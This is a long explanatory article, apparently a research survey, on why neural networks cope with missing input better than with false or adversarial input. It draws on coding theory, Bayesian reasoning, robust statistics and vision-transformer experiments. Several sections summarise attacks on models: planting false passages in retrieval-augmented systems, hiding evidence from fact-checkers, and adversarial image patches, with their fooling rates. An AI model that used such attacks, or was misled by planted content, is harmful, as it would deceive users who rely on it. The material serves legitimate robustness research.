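# Why neural networks tolerate absent evidence yet break under contradictory or misleading evidence

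## What are absent and contradictory evidence, and what counts as tolerating them?

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or a written answer. Their inputs are often incomplete or wrong. Something may hide part of a photograph, or a web search may return a page with false information. Many networks cope much better with missing information than with false information. A vision model can often name an object with half of the picture blanked out, but misname it when someone alters a few small squares. Language models show related contrasts between missing and false facts, although not in every task, and sometimes a missing fact does more harm.

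### One question and five passages

Suppose a system answers the question "What is the highest mountain?" from five passages of text it has just fetched. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same question to explain attacks on such systems. The correct answer is Mount Everest, and the attacker wants the system to answer Mount Fuji. Everest is 8,849 metres high and Fuji is 3,776, according to *Beyond Elevation* (2022), a study of how to measure mountains. When the input is intact, all five passages name Everest.

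If we delete two of them, the remaining three all name Everest, and nothing in the input supports a different answer. Absent evidence is a part of the input that someone has blanked out, deleted or never supplied, with nothing false put in its place. The system has less information, but what it still has is correct.

Filling the two empty slots with a history of skiing and a recipe for soup adds irrelevant evidence, which takes up room without bearing on the question. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) borrows an exact definition from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats degrees of belief as probabilities. Here $H$ is the hypothesis that Everest is the highest mountain, $E$ is a passage and $\theta$ is background knowledge. The passage confirms $H$ if $P(H \mid E, \theta) > P(H \mid \theta)$, disconfirms it if $P(H \mid E, \theta) < P(H \mid \theta)$,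 and is irrelevant if the two are equal. A deleted passage doesn't appear in these formulas, since there is no $E$ to condition on (unless the gap is itself informative, as an empty signature line would be).

Real search errors are rarely as harmless as retrieving a soup recipe. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) includes a condition very close to this one, with three supporting passages and two "hard negatives", passages that the search engine ranked highly although they don't contain the answer. An example would be an article on Himalayan climbing that never says which peak is highest.

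If the two passages instead name Fuji, they are contradictory evidence, which is any part of the input that points to a different answer from the rest of the input or from what the model learned in training. They are also misleading evidence, which is any content that points to a wrong answer, whether or not it visibly conflicts with anything. The two categories overlap but are not the same. If all five passages name Fuji, the input is consistent but misleading, and the only conflict is with what the model learned in training. A correct new document contradicts a model that has memorised an outdated fact, but it is not misleading. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) separates disagreement among fetched documents from disagreement between the documents and the model's memory. Both are called knowledge conflict.

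In the last case, four passages name Everest, and the fifth adds that twelve climbers reached its summit on 3 May, which the other four don't mention. This is an unsupported premise, a statement given to the model that its source neither confirms nor denies. It doesn't change the answer to the original question. But if the user then asks how many people stood on the highest mountain that day, the model has a number it can use and nothing to check it against. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, puts such premises in the question instead of a passage, and notes that they are invented but not shown to be false. A model that accepts one may only be reasoning conditionally, as a cooperative listener does in conversation.

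Published papers don't use the same terms for these kinds of evidence, which matters when comparing their numbers. Kim and colleagues use "conflicting evidence" for a text in which they have replaced every sentence with one that conflicts with the original. Such a text can be consistent with itself, so it is misleading evidence that may contradict only the model's memory. Their "contradictory evidence" keeps the whole true text and adds reversed versions of about half its sentences, so the text contradicts itself.

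### The systems

The mountain system combines a search engine with a language model. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token until it has written an answer. Its input is the whole sequence, including the instructions, the question and any documents. Its parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and holds in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

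Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a method of answering a question using documents fetched for it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects near each other. A retriever turns the question into a vector too and picks the passages that match it best, and the language model then reads those passages together with the question. The system therefore has two stores of knowledge, the model's weights and the documents, and its operators can update the documents without retraining anything. However, the retriever matches passages by topic, not truth. Setiawan notes that a misleading passage can rank as highly as a truthful one.

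The basic system for images is a classifier, which assigns each input one label from a fixed list, usually by scoring every label and taking the highest. Much of the work on missing and altered image parts uses a kind of classifier called a vision transformer. The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches has 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds information about its position, and passes the sequence through layers of attention. In each attention layer, a patch's new vector is a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, and the network computes new weights for every image. A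 patch that receives large weights can therefore affect all the others within a single layer.

A convolutional network, the older design for images, combines only nearby pixels or features in each layer. An altered region therefore affects only its surroundings at first, and its influence spreads through later layers. An image patch here corresponds to one of the five passages, because it is a piece of the input that can go missing or contain something false while the other pieces stay the same.

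### Two meanings of "tolerate"

A system that still answers "Everest" after losing two passages has tolerated the loss. This is answer preservation, which means giving the same answer on a damaged input as on the intact one. People also credit a system with coping when it detects a problem and abstains, which means it declines to answer because the input does not settle the question.

A language model can respond differently to absent and contradictory evidence, as one tax case shows. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) give models short descriptions of American taxpayers and ask for the tax due, or a null value if the facts don't determine it. In 2017 Alice earned \$39,212, her husband Bob had no income, and the couple filed separately. Alice owes \$6,621, which OpenAI's GPT-5 mini computes correctly. When the text says only that Alice "had income", the model returns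 null. When the text gives the amount but says in one sentence that the couple file jointly and in another that they file separately, the model still returns \$6,621.

On that contradicted input, GPT-5 mini preserves the answer but does not notice the defect. With the income missing, it does the reverse. Preserving the answer would have been a fault in that case, because the model could not legitimately reach \$6,621 without knowing what Alice earned. A single "robustness" score can therefore reward opposite behaviours. Sadowski and Chudziak report both measures, counting an answer as preserved if it falls within 10% of the correct answer to the intact case.

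The right behaviour depends on whether the remaining input settles the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if there exists an answer $A'$ that is plausible given the information in $C$. Ideally, a model answers correctly when the context and its own knowledge together are enough, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. If two of five passages are missing and the other three name Everest, the context is still sufficient, so the model has no reason to abstain. If those two passages are present but name Fuji, the context is insufficient unless something in the passages shows which answer to believe.

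Five passages that name Fuji as the highest mountain still count as sufficient, because Joren and colleagues' definition doesn't require the passages to be true. They left truth out deliberately, since a working system has no answer key to check against. A model that follows the sufficiency rule exactly will decline to answer whenever evidence is missing, but it will still answer that Fuji is the highest mountain.

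In fact-checking, abstention is an ordinary output. The standard dataset, FEVER, labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". If we removed every passage about Everest, the correct label for "Everest is the highest mountain" would become "not enough info", even though the claim is still true.

A language model may well label a claim "supported" without being given any evidence, because it learned the fact in training. This spoils many simple tests of tolerance. The Everest example is a poor test item because almost any language model can answer it without passages. In Lewis and colleagues' original system, 11.8% of answers on one question set were correct even when no retrieved document contained the answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) deliberately withholds evidence from a fact-checking model, and for this reason does not treat a firm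 verdict in that condition as a clear error. Setiawan also asks every question without documents to measure separately what the model has memorized.

### Removed or replaced, by chance or by an adversary

Damage varies in what happens to the content, and also in who or what decides where it falls. Crossing the two gives four cases.

| | Chance decides | An adversary decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Content removed** | Random patches of an image go blank; two of the five passages fail to load | An attacker blanks the patches that matter most to the network, or hides the passages that name Everest |
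| **Content replaced** | Noise falls on random patches; the search returns a mistaken page | An attacker chooses the pixels of a patch, or plants passages that name Fuji |

The familiar contrast, half an image blanked at random against a few patches under an attacker's control, runs diagonally from the top left of this table to the bottom right. It changes two things at once. If the network survives the blanking and fails under attack, the cause could be that the new content is false, or it could be that somebody searched for the most damaging change available. An attacker who may only delete can search too. (The amount of damage usually differs as well, which makes the contrast more striking and no easier to interpret.)

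Adversarial removal is the easiest of the four cases to forget. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) comes close to it in a run that removes the most salient parts of each image first; another run removes parts at random. For text, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, divide attacks on fact-checkers into camouflaging, which hides the relevant evidence, and planting, which introduces false evidence. Both have precedents on Wikipedia, where editors have deleted mentions of political scandals and changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". Plain deletion can look suspicious, so Abdelnabi and Fritz's camouflage works as a "smarter delete" that rewrites a sentence to leave out the evidence the fact-checker needs while the page still looks complete.

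Some experiments change only one thing. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, stay in the bottom row. They overwrite patches either with natural corruptions at random positions or with pixels that an attack algorithm has refined over 10,000 steps. The amounts still differ, since the reported corruptions cover between 32 and all 196 patches and the attacks cover between one and four. Setiawan stays close to the left-hand column, because a fixed procedure picks the false name and nobody searches for the most harmful wording. The model gets five passages without the answer in one condition, and four such passages plus one true passage edited to support a wrong answer in another. Neither set contains the correct answer, so any difference in behaviour comes from the false passage.

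That design avoids a problem with most others, in which adding misleading passages also removes correct ones. When two Fuji passages replace two Everest passages in a set of five, the loss of the Everest passages might cause some of the harm by itself. Xiang and colleagues include this effect in their account of an attack, where a system that reads a fixed number of passages loses a benign one for each malicious one injected.

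Hiding a word's vector after encoding does not fully remove the word, because the network has already mixed information about it into the vectors of the words around it. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared this kind of masking with deleting the word from the sentence before encoding. The two agreed only weakly in their effect on the model's class probabilities, partly because deletion also shifts the position of every later word.

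In images the usual stand-in for absence is a plain patch, and Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, use one to separate covering from deceiving. Their attack digitally pastes a patterned square, standing in for a printed patch that someone could wear, over the middle of a person in a photograph, so that a detection model fails to find the person. Before scoring it, they put a grey square of the same size in the same place and keep only the set $G$ of images in which the model still finds the person. With $f_i = 1$ when the attacker's square then defeats the model on image $i$, and 0 otherwise, the success rate of the attack is

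$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} f_i .$$

An image on which the grey square alone is enough to hide the person never enters the count.

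## Why is a false report costlier than a missing one in principle?

A grey square over part of an image hides the pixels beneath it. An attacker's square of the same size hides the same pixels and also adds evidence for a wrong answer. In several simple settings, we can prove that this does exactly twice as much harm as hiding the pixels alone. The proofs concern ideal decoders and ideal reasoners, and trained networks may not behave like either.

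### Erasures and flips

Suppose a sender transmits one bit as five copies, so that 0 becomes 00000 and 1 becomes 11111. An erasure replaces a copy with a blank, so the receiver knows which copy is missing. A flip changes a 1 to a 0, or the reverse, and the receiver can't tell which copies have changed. After four erasures, the one remaining copy is still enough to recover the bit. After two flips, 11111 might arrive as 00111, and a majority vote still gives 1. A third flip could make it 00011, and the vote would then wrongly give 0.

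The general rule uses the minimum distance $d$ of a code, which is the smallest number of positions in which any two of its permitted sequences differ. For the five copies, $d = 5$. A receiver can always recover from $t$ erasures and $s$ flips when

$$t + 2s < d .$$

After $t$ erasures, the sent sequence and any rival still differ in at least $d - t$ of the visible positions. Each flip moves the received sequence one step away from the sent one and can also move it one step towards the rival, so it can reduce the difference between the two distances by two. After $s$ flips, the sent sequence is still closer as long as $2s < d - t$. With five copies, two erasures and one flip are therefore safe, but one erasure and two flips leave a tie.

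A flip does more harm than an erasure because the receiver doesn't know where it is. If the receiver knew which copies had flipped, it could discard them, and each flip would do no more harm than an erasure. With single bits, it could even flip them back. A receiver that may abstain also does better. If it declines to answer whenever the five copies disagree, it makes a mistake only when all five flip, since four flips still leave one correct copy.

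Sources often deserve unequal weight. Let $x_i = +1$ if passage $i$ names Everest and $-1$ if it names Fuji, let $w_i$ be the passage's weight, and let $S = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The answer is Everest if $S$ is positive and Fuji if it is negative. Deleting a passage that names Everest lowers $S$ by $w_i$, while changing it to name Fuji lowers $S$ by $2w_i$. Suppose an encyclopedia has weight 5, four other passages have weight 1 each, and all five name Everest, so that $S = 9$. Deleting the encyclopedia leaves $S = 4$, and the answer is still Everest. If the encyclopedia names Fuji instead, $S$ falls to $-1$ and the answer becomes Fuji, even though four of the five passages are correct.

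A false report can do more than twice the damage of a missing one if votes can be larger than 1 in magnitude. Changing one of the minor passages from +1 to −10 also takes $S$ from 9 to −2. Deletion removes only what a source contributed, while replacement can also subtract as much as the permitted range allows. Certified defences for image classifiers are based on this arithmetic of margins. By similar arithmetic, distributed systems need more replicas to tolerate components that send wrong values than to tolerate components that go silent.

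### From codes to neurons

A basic artificial neuron is a weighted vote too. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. Raviv, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CodNN*, use this to carry the coding rule over to neurons with inputs of +1 and −1. An erased input becomes 0, which is a move of one unit, and a flipped input moves two units. If $E(x)$ is the input after encoding, $v$ the neuron's weights and $\mu$ its threshold, the distance that matters is

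$$d = \min_x \frac{|E(x) \cdot v - \mu|}{\max_j |v_j|} ,$$

and the output stays correct whenever $t + 2s < d$.

Raviv and colleagues give a small example, a neuron that outputs the sign of $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$, with zero counting as positive. For the input (1, −1, 1), the sum is −1. Erasing $x_2$ makes the sum 0, so the output is wrong. They then add a fourth input, the product $x_1x_2x_3$, which is −1 here and lowers the sum to −2. The neuron now gives the right output when any one input is erased, but flipping $x_2$ still makes the sum 0 and the output wrong.

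One such extra bit protects any neuron with weights of +1 and −1 against any single erasure. Without redundancy, there is no such guarantee, because every neuron whose output varies has two possible inputs that differ in one bit and fall on opposite sides of its threshold. In CodNN, an engineer supplies the redundancy by adding the extra input and changing the weights, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce anything similar.

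El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, ask how many failed neurons an ordinary network can tolerate. A crashed neuron sends 0, while a "Byzantine" neuron can send any value. Suppose a network with one layer of neurons is accurate to within $\epsilon'$, the task requires accuracy only to within $\epsilon$, and the largest weight from a neuron to the output is $w_m$. The network then tolerates up to $(\epsilon - \epsilon')/w_m$ crashed neurons. If Byzantine neurons can send values up to $C$, the limit for them is $(\epsilon - \epsilon')/(C w_m)$, and if their values are unbounded, no network tolerates even one.

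When $C = 1$, the two limits are equal and the factor of two disappears. The neurons in this model output values between 0 and 1, so a silent neuron is already at one end of the range, and a false value within the range can do no more harm than silence. An erasure does half as much harm as a flip only if the blank is neutral, as 0 is between −1 and +1. A black rectangle in a photograph may not be neutral for a vision model.

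Even tolerance of missing neurons depends on having spare ones. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) points out that if a network could lose some neurons without any effect, its designers could have left them out. People build networks with spare neurons because nobody knows the smallest number that would do the job.

### Five sources that are right 80% of the time

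A Bayesian reasoner weighs each report by how reliable its source is. Suppose the highest mountain is either Everest or Fuji, and the reasoner starts with no preference. Five independent sources each name the correct mountain 80% of the time. A source is four times as likely to name Everest if Everest is the right answer (0.8) as if Fuji is (0.2). Each report of Everest therefore multiplies the odds on Everest by 4, each report of Fuji divides them by 4, and a missing report leaves them unchanged.

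| Reports | Odds on Everest | Probability of Everest |
|---|---|---|
| Five for Everest | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Three for Everest, two missing | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three for Everest, two for Fuji | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two for Everest, three for Fuji | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Losing two of the five reports divides the odds by 16. Reversing those two instead divides the odds by 256, which is 16 squared, so the log-odds again fall by twice as much.

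In the last row, the reasoner favours the wrong mountain despite reasoning correctly. Background knowledge can prevent this. A reasoner who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for Everest still favours it by 250 to 1 after the same five reports.

A missing report drops out because the reasoner can average over everything it might have said. If $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the visible reports and $H$ is a hypothesis about the answer, then

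$$P(r_1, r_2, r_3 \mid H) = \sum_{r_4, r_5} P(r_1, \ldots, r_5 \mid H) = \prod_{i=1}^{3} P(r_i \mid H) .$$

The probabilities of the missing reports' possible values sum to 1 under either hypothesis, so the reasoner doesn't need to know how reliable the missing sources were. This works if a report's absence is not evidence about the answer. Statisticians call data missing completely at random when the process that hides values is independent of the values.

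The reasoner can't average in this way over a report that is present and disagrees. It needs to know how far to trust the report, and its conclusion can depend heavily on the answer. A report of Fuji from a source that is right with probability $p$ divides the odds on Everest by $p/(1-p)$. Three reports for Everest from the original sources put the odds at 64 to 1 before two other sources report Fuji. If those two are no better than coin tosses, each divides the odds by 1, which leaves them at 64 to 1, as if the two reports were missing. If they are right 95% of the time, each divides the odds by 19, and the reasoner should favour Fuji by nearly 6 to 1. If they are right only 20% of the time, their reports count in Everest's favour and the odds rise to 1,024 to 1. If both are right 80% of the time but one copied the other, they count as a single report and the odds are 16 to 1.

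### Compromise or rejection

Often the only clue to a source's reliability is that it disagrees with other evidence. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review 50 years of work on what a Bayesian should conclude in that situation. *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti. *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) recounts how Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 then worked on the simplest case, where several observations bear on one unknown quantity.

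Suppose five sources report the height of Everest. Four say 8,849 metres, and the fifth gives Fuji's height, 3,776 metres. If the reasoner assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the best estimate is the average, 7,834 metres, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 metres. The reasoner is then almost certain of a height that no source reported. O'Hagan and Pericchi describe this kind of compromise as typical of models built on the normal distribution. It arises because the probability of an error falls extremely fast as its size increases. Under this distribution, one error of 5,073 metres is less probable than four errors of 1,015 metres together with one of 4,058.

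A heavy-tailed distribution makes large errors rare but plausible. Student's t-distribution is the standard example. The table compares the two assumptions, using a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 10 metres. The estimate is the most probable height.

| How far the fifth report falls below the other four | Shift in the estimate, normal errors | Shift in the estimate, t-distributed errors |
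|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 4 metres | 2.5 metres |
| 100 metres | 20 metres | 1 metre |
| 5,073 metres | 1,015 metres | 2 centimetres |

With t-distributed errors, the reasoner compromises between reports when they disagree slightly and rejects the outlier when the disagreement is large. But *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* shows that if the reasoner must also estimate the typical size of the errors, each rejected outlier still affects the conclusion. With t-distributed errors, it pushes the estimated error size upward, which leaves the reasoner less sure of the reports it keeps.

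Heavy tails don't show which source is right. If one source says 8,849, another says 3,776, and both have the same tails, the result is two peaks of probability and no reason to choose between them. When the tails differ, the conflict usually resolves in favour of the source with the lighter tails, so whoever sets up the model decides in advance which source may be badly wrong. Gagnon (2021) applies the same idea to conflicts between prior beliefs and data, and studies heavy-tailed priors that lose influence when the data contradict them. The designer of a retrieval system faces an equivalent choice about whether the documents should override the system's memory or the reverse.

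The method fails when false sources agree. If three of the five sources give 3,776, the reasoner rejects the two correct ones. O'Hagan and Pericchi also warn that the proofs cover simple models and "do not begin to address" the complexity of the models that statisticians routinely use.

### When someone chooses what goes missing

So far, missing reports have been harmless because their absence did not depend on their content. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) gives examples where this fails. Supporters of one political party may answer surveys less often than other voters, and people with depression may be less likely to answer health surveys.

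Suppose a town has 100 voters, of whom 60 support a new bridge and 40 oppose it. If 30 randomly chosen voters don't reply to a survey, we expect 42 replies in favour and 28 against, which is still 60% support. If the 30 who don't reply are all supporters, the replies split 30 to 40, and support appears to be 43% even though every reply is true. A town with 43% support and random silence could produce the same replies, so we can't determine from the replies alone which town we surveyed.

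An adversary who chooses which readings to delete can do as much harm as one who chooses false readings to add. Suppose there are ten readings, the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the adversary wants to lower their median, which is 5.5. Deleting the three highest readings lowers it to 4, and so does adding three extremely low ones. Replacing the three highest with extremely low ones lowers it to 2.5, twice the shift, because a replacement combines a deletion and an addition. The mean is more vulnerable to additions than the median is. Deleting the three highest readings lowers the mean to 4 as well, but adding three low ones can lower it without limit.

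The same doubling holds for the best possible estimators. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) studies normally distributed data in which an adversary corrupts a small fraction $\varepsilon$. No method can guarantee an error in the mean below about $1.25\varepsilon$ standard deviations if the adversary can only add points, or below about $2.51\varepsilon$ if it can also remove genuine ones. Removal also makes the computation harder. Fast algorithms come within a constant factor of the limit when the adversary only adds points, but a broad class of algorithms provably cannot do so in reasonable time when it also removes them.

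Deleting very little data can overturn a conclusion that was a close call. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) presents a method for finding the observations whose removal would change a result most. In one analysis of about 22,000 observations, removing around 0.5% of them reversed the sign of the estimated treatment effect for most outcomes. Removing 197 observations changed one estimate from 0.113, with a standard error of 0.023, to −0.006.

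The harm from selective deletion depends on the limits placed on it. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) studies an adversary who sees each value and sets the probability that it disappears, up to a cap $\varepsilon$. The error in the estimated mean can still shrink to zero as the sample grows, even if the cap exceeds one half. By contrast, an adversary who adds false values can keep the error at roughly $\varepsilon$ however large the sample is.

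With enough data, we can tell two bell curves apart even if an adversary hides up to half the values at any point. Suppose their centres differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The curves have almost the same height near the middle, but the ratio of their heights grows as we move outwards. The adversary can disguise a ratio of up to 2. Beyond about 3.5 standard deviations the ratio is larger than that, so enough readings that far out reveal which curve is the true one, but only about one reading in 4,000 lies there on a given side. If the centres differ by only 0.1, we have to look about 7 standard deviations out, where there is one reading in several hundred billion. The amount of data needed therefore soon becomes impractical as the difference shrinks.

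The argument also relies on knowing that the data follow a bell curve. Ma and colleagues show that if we know only that the variance is finite, selective deletion can also leave an error that more data cannot remove. When the contamination is light, this error is still smaller than the error from arbitrary false values.

For an ideal reasoner, a visible gap can't be worse than a false value. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that we can fill every gap with an arbitrary number and treat these numbers as outliers, so a method that tolerates false values also tolerates gaps. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) gives a partial converse. If a statistic hardly changes from one large subset of the data to another, we can recover it after someone has added false data.

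*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) shows that enough tolerance of deletion implies some tolerance of false additions. Suppose an adversary supplies 20% of a data set, and removing up to a quarter of the genuine points moves their mean by at most $\sigma$. We can estimate that mean by searching for any 80% of the full set whose mean is equally stable. This subset shares at least three quarters of its points with the genuine data, so both means lie within $\sigma$ of the mean of the shared points, and within $2\sigma$ of each other. The search can take exponentially long.

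The stability condition, though, covers every possible removal, including the most damaging one. Keeping the same answer when random patches go blank is a much easier test, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a vision model that passes it will withstand false patches. The theorem also concerns a mean computed by a suitable method, and training doesn't ensure that a network uses one. GPT-5 mini computed a tax bill when given two contradictory filing statuses. An ideal reasoner with no reason to favour either status would put the odds at 1 to 1 and abstain.

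## What happens when part of an image is removed, and when it is replaced?

Image classifiers are good for testing whether trained networks behave like these ideal reasoners, because an experimenter can blank or overwrite any patch of an image without changing the rest. Most of the tests use ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories.

### Blanking patches at random

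In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) cut each photograph into the usual 196 patches and set the pixels in a random selection of them to zero. With half the patches blank, a small vision transformer called DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size, fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, was still right 37% of the time with 90% of the patches blank.

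The transformers' internal vectors also changed less. Naseer and colleagues took the vector from which each network computes its answer and correlated its values for the intact and damaged images. With half the patches removed, the correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. In DeiT-B's later layers, most of the attention went to the remaining patches.

Like transformers, some convolutional networks tolerate gaps. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets* reran the test in 2022 and found that four older convolutional networks did as badly as ResNet-50, with accuracy halved after a loss of about 10% of the patches and close to zero after 40%. But ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, kept much of its accuracy with half the image gone. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reports that RepLKNet, whose layers each combine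 pixels from a very wide area, becomes more accurate than a vision transformer when nearly all of the image is blank.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 networks on 5,000 images and varied the size of the holes. The table gives accuracy for four of the networks. Swin-B is a transformer that computes attention within small windows instead of across the whole image.

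| Damage | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| Half the image blank, in 16-pixel squares | 2.4% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 93.3% |
| Half the image blank, in 8-pixel squares | 0.6% | 58.1% | 40.0% | 88.4% |

The intact networks got nearly all of these images right, so the figures run higher than Naseer's. What's more interesting is the difference between the last two rows, where the missing area is the same. ViT-B works with 16-pixel patches, so a 16-pixel hole removes a patch completely and leaves its neighbours whole. If half of the 8-pixel squares are blank instead, only about one patch in 16 is intact, and seven in eight are part picture and part black. ConvNeXt-B also loses about 30 points, so the mismatch with ViT-B's patches can't be the whole explanation. Smaller holes also create many more edges between picture and black,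 and a network may treat those edges as content. (Scattered gaps don't always favour convolutional networks, though. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), transformers did substantially better under dispersed occlusion.)

Training matters as well as architecture. In *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022), both a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer tolerated blanking better if they had first learned to fill in masked parts of images. *Growing to See* (2026) finds large differences even among networks trained this way. With half the input masked, one network kept about 75% of its clean accuracy when the researchers built up its layers in stages during training, and about 52% when it had its full depth from the start. The choice between the two methods made little difference for DINOv3, a more recent family.

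Real obstructions differ from black squares because they have their own shapes and textures. *PoseBench* (2026) tests how well vision models capture an object's pose, and sorts its photographs by how much of the object is visible. As visibility falls below a quarter, scores drop least for DINOv2 models and most for BEiT and ordinary supervised transformers. BEiT also learns by predicting masked patches, so this kind of training doesn't guarantee tolerance of obstructions. DeiT III's scores hardly drop, but only because they are poor even when the whole object is visible.

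A flat curve can also mean that the task hardly needs the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan and Walter, 2026) removed a substantial fraction of the image tokens from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and scores on a widely used benchmark barely changed. The models' support for the right answer could weaken while the answer stayed the same. Like the Everest question, such a benchmark is a poor test of tolerance. Naseer's result is less open to this objection, because reliably picking the right category out of 1,000 requires information from the image. But it doesn't show how much of the remaining information comes from the object and how much from its surroundings.

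### One patch under an attacker's control

Another weakness of Naseer's comparison is that DeiT and ResNet-50 differ in training as well as in design. DeiT's training uses heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), and the standard ResNet's doesn't. Gu and colleagues show how much such details can matter. On a set of small images, one adversarial patch fooled a ResNet-18 51.3% of the time when it was trained with one normalisation technique, and 71.1% when they added a second, although accuracy on intact images hardly changed. They therefore trained ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-small, and ResNet-18 with the same settings as DeiT-tiny. The networks in each pair were similar in size and accuracy.

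They then compared random natural corruption with adversarial patches, using only images that both networks in a pair classified correctly. They used 15 kinds of corruption, all at the highest severity. The attack adjusts the patch's pixels to make the correct class less probable, which requires full access to the network. The fooling rate is the share of images that the network then gets wrong.

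| Patches changed, out of 196 | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| 96, natural corruption | 7.4% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 31.6% |
| 196, natural corruption | 38.9% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 61.3% |
| 1, adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2, adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 4, adversarial | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

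One adversarial patch covering half a percent of the image harms DeiT-small more than severe corruption of the entire picture. The ranking of the architectures also reverses, since in both pairs the transformer is more tolerant of random damage but more fragile under attack. So we can't use tolerance of random damage to predict resistance to an attacker, at least when comparing these designs. None of the patches are blank, so this comparison is still between random and adversarial damage, not between absent and false evidence.

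Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. In their visualisations, DeiT gives little weight to naturally corrupted patches, even when these cover the main object, but an adversarial patch draws weight away from the object. They quantified the second effect with gradients, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the network's score for a class. The adversarial patch held about 2.0% of the total gradient in DeiT-small, four times its share of the image area, and 0.4% in ResNet-50. The most sensitive pixel lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.2% for ResNet-50.

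The networks clearly differ, but in more than 90% of cases DeiT-small's most sensitive pixel was still outside the patch. Gradients also aren't the same as attention weights, so they are only indirect evidence about attention either way. The comparison with Mixer, a network that cuts an image into the same kind of patches but has no attention, is more persuasive. One adversarial patch fooled Mixer 31.4% of the time, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50.

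If attention concentrates too heavily on the attacked patch, spreading it more evenly should help. Gu and colleagues divided the attention scores by a "temperature" greater than 1 before converting them into weights, which makes the weights more equal. This made the vision transformers harder to fool and rarely reduced their accuracy on intact images. It made little difference to Swin, which was already about as resistant as the convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues suggest that Swin's small attention windows prevent a single patch from influencing the whole image at once.

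Using a different attack, Shao (2023) found the opposite for Swin in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*. Shao trained patches that work on any image and push the network towards a chosen wrong class. A square patch 64 pixels wide, about 8% of the image, succeeded 69.6% of the time against ViT-B and 96.8% against Swin-B. Which architecture is more robust therefore depends on the attack, and probably also on the training, since Shao used publicly available networks and Gu and colleagues trained their own.

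Shao's patches also avoid a practical limit of Gu and colleagues' earlier attack, which worked best when the adversarial patch lined up with the patches into which the network divides an image. When Gu and colleagues moved a finished patch by 16 pixels, so that it exactly covered another of DeiT-tiny's patches, it still fooled the network in up to 29% of cases. When they moved it by one pixel instead, the rate was under 3%. A new patch optimised for an unaligned position did better, fooling DeiT-small 47.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% for an aligned one. Shao's patches work wherever they are placed, but they have to be larger. A 48-pixel square succeeded against ViT-B only 6.7% of the time, and an 80-pixel square 97.1% of the time.

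### An attacker who can only cover things up

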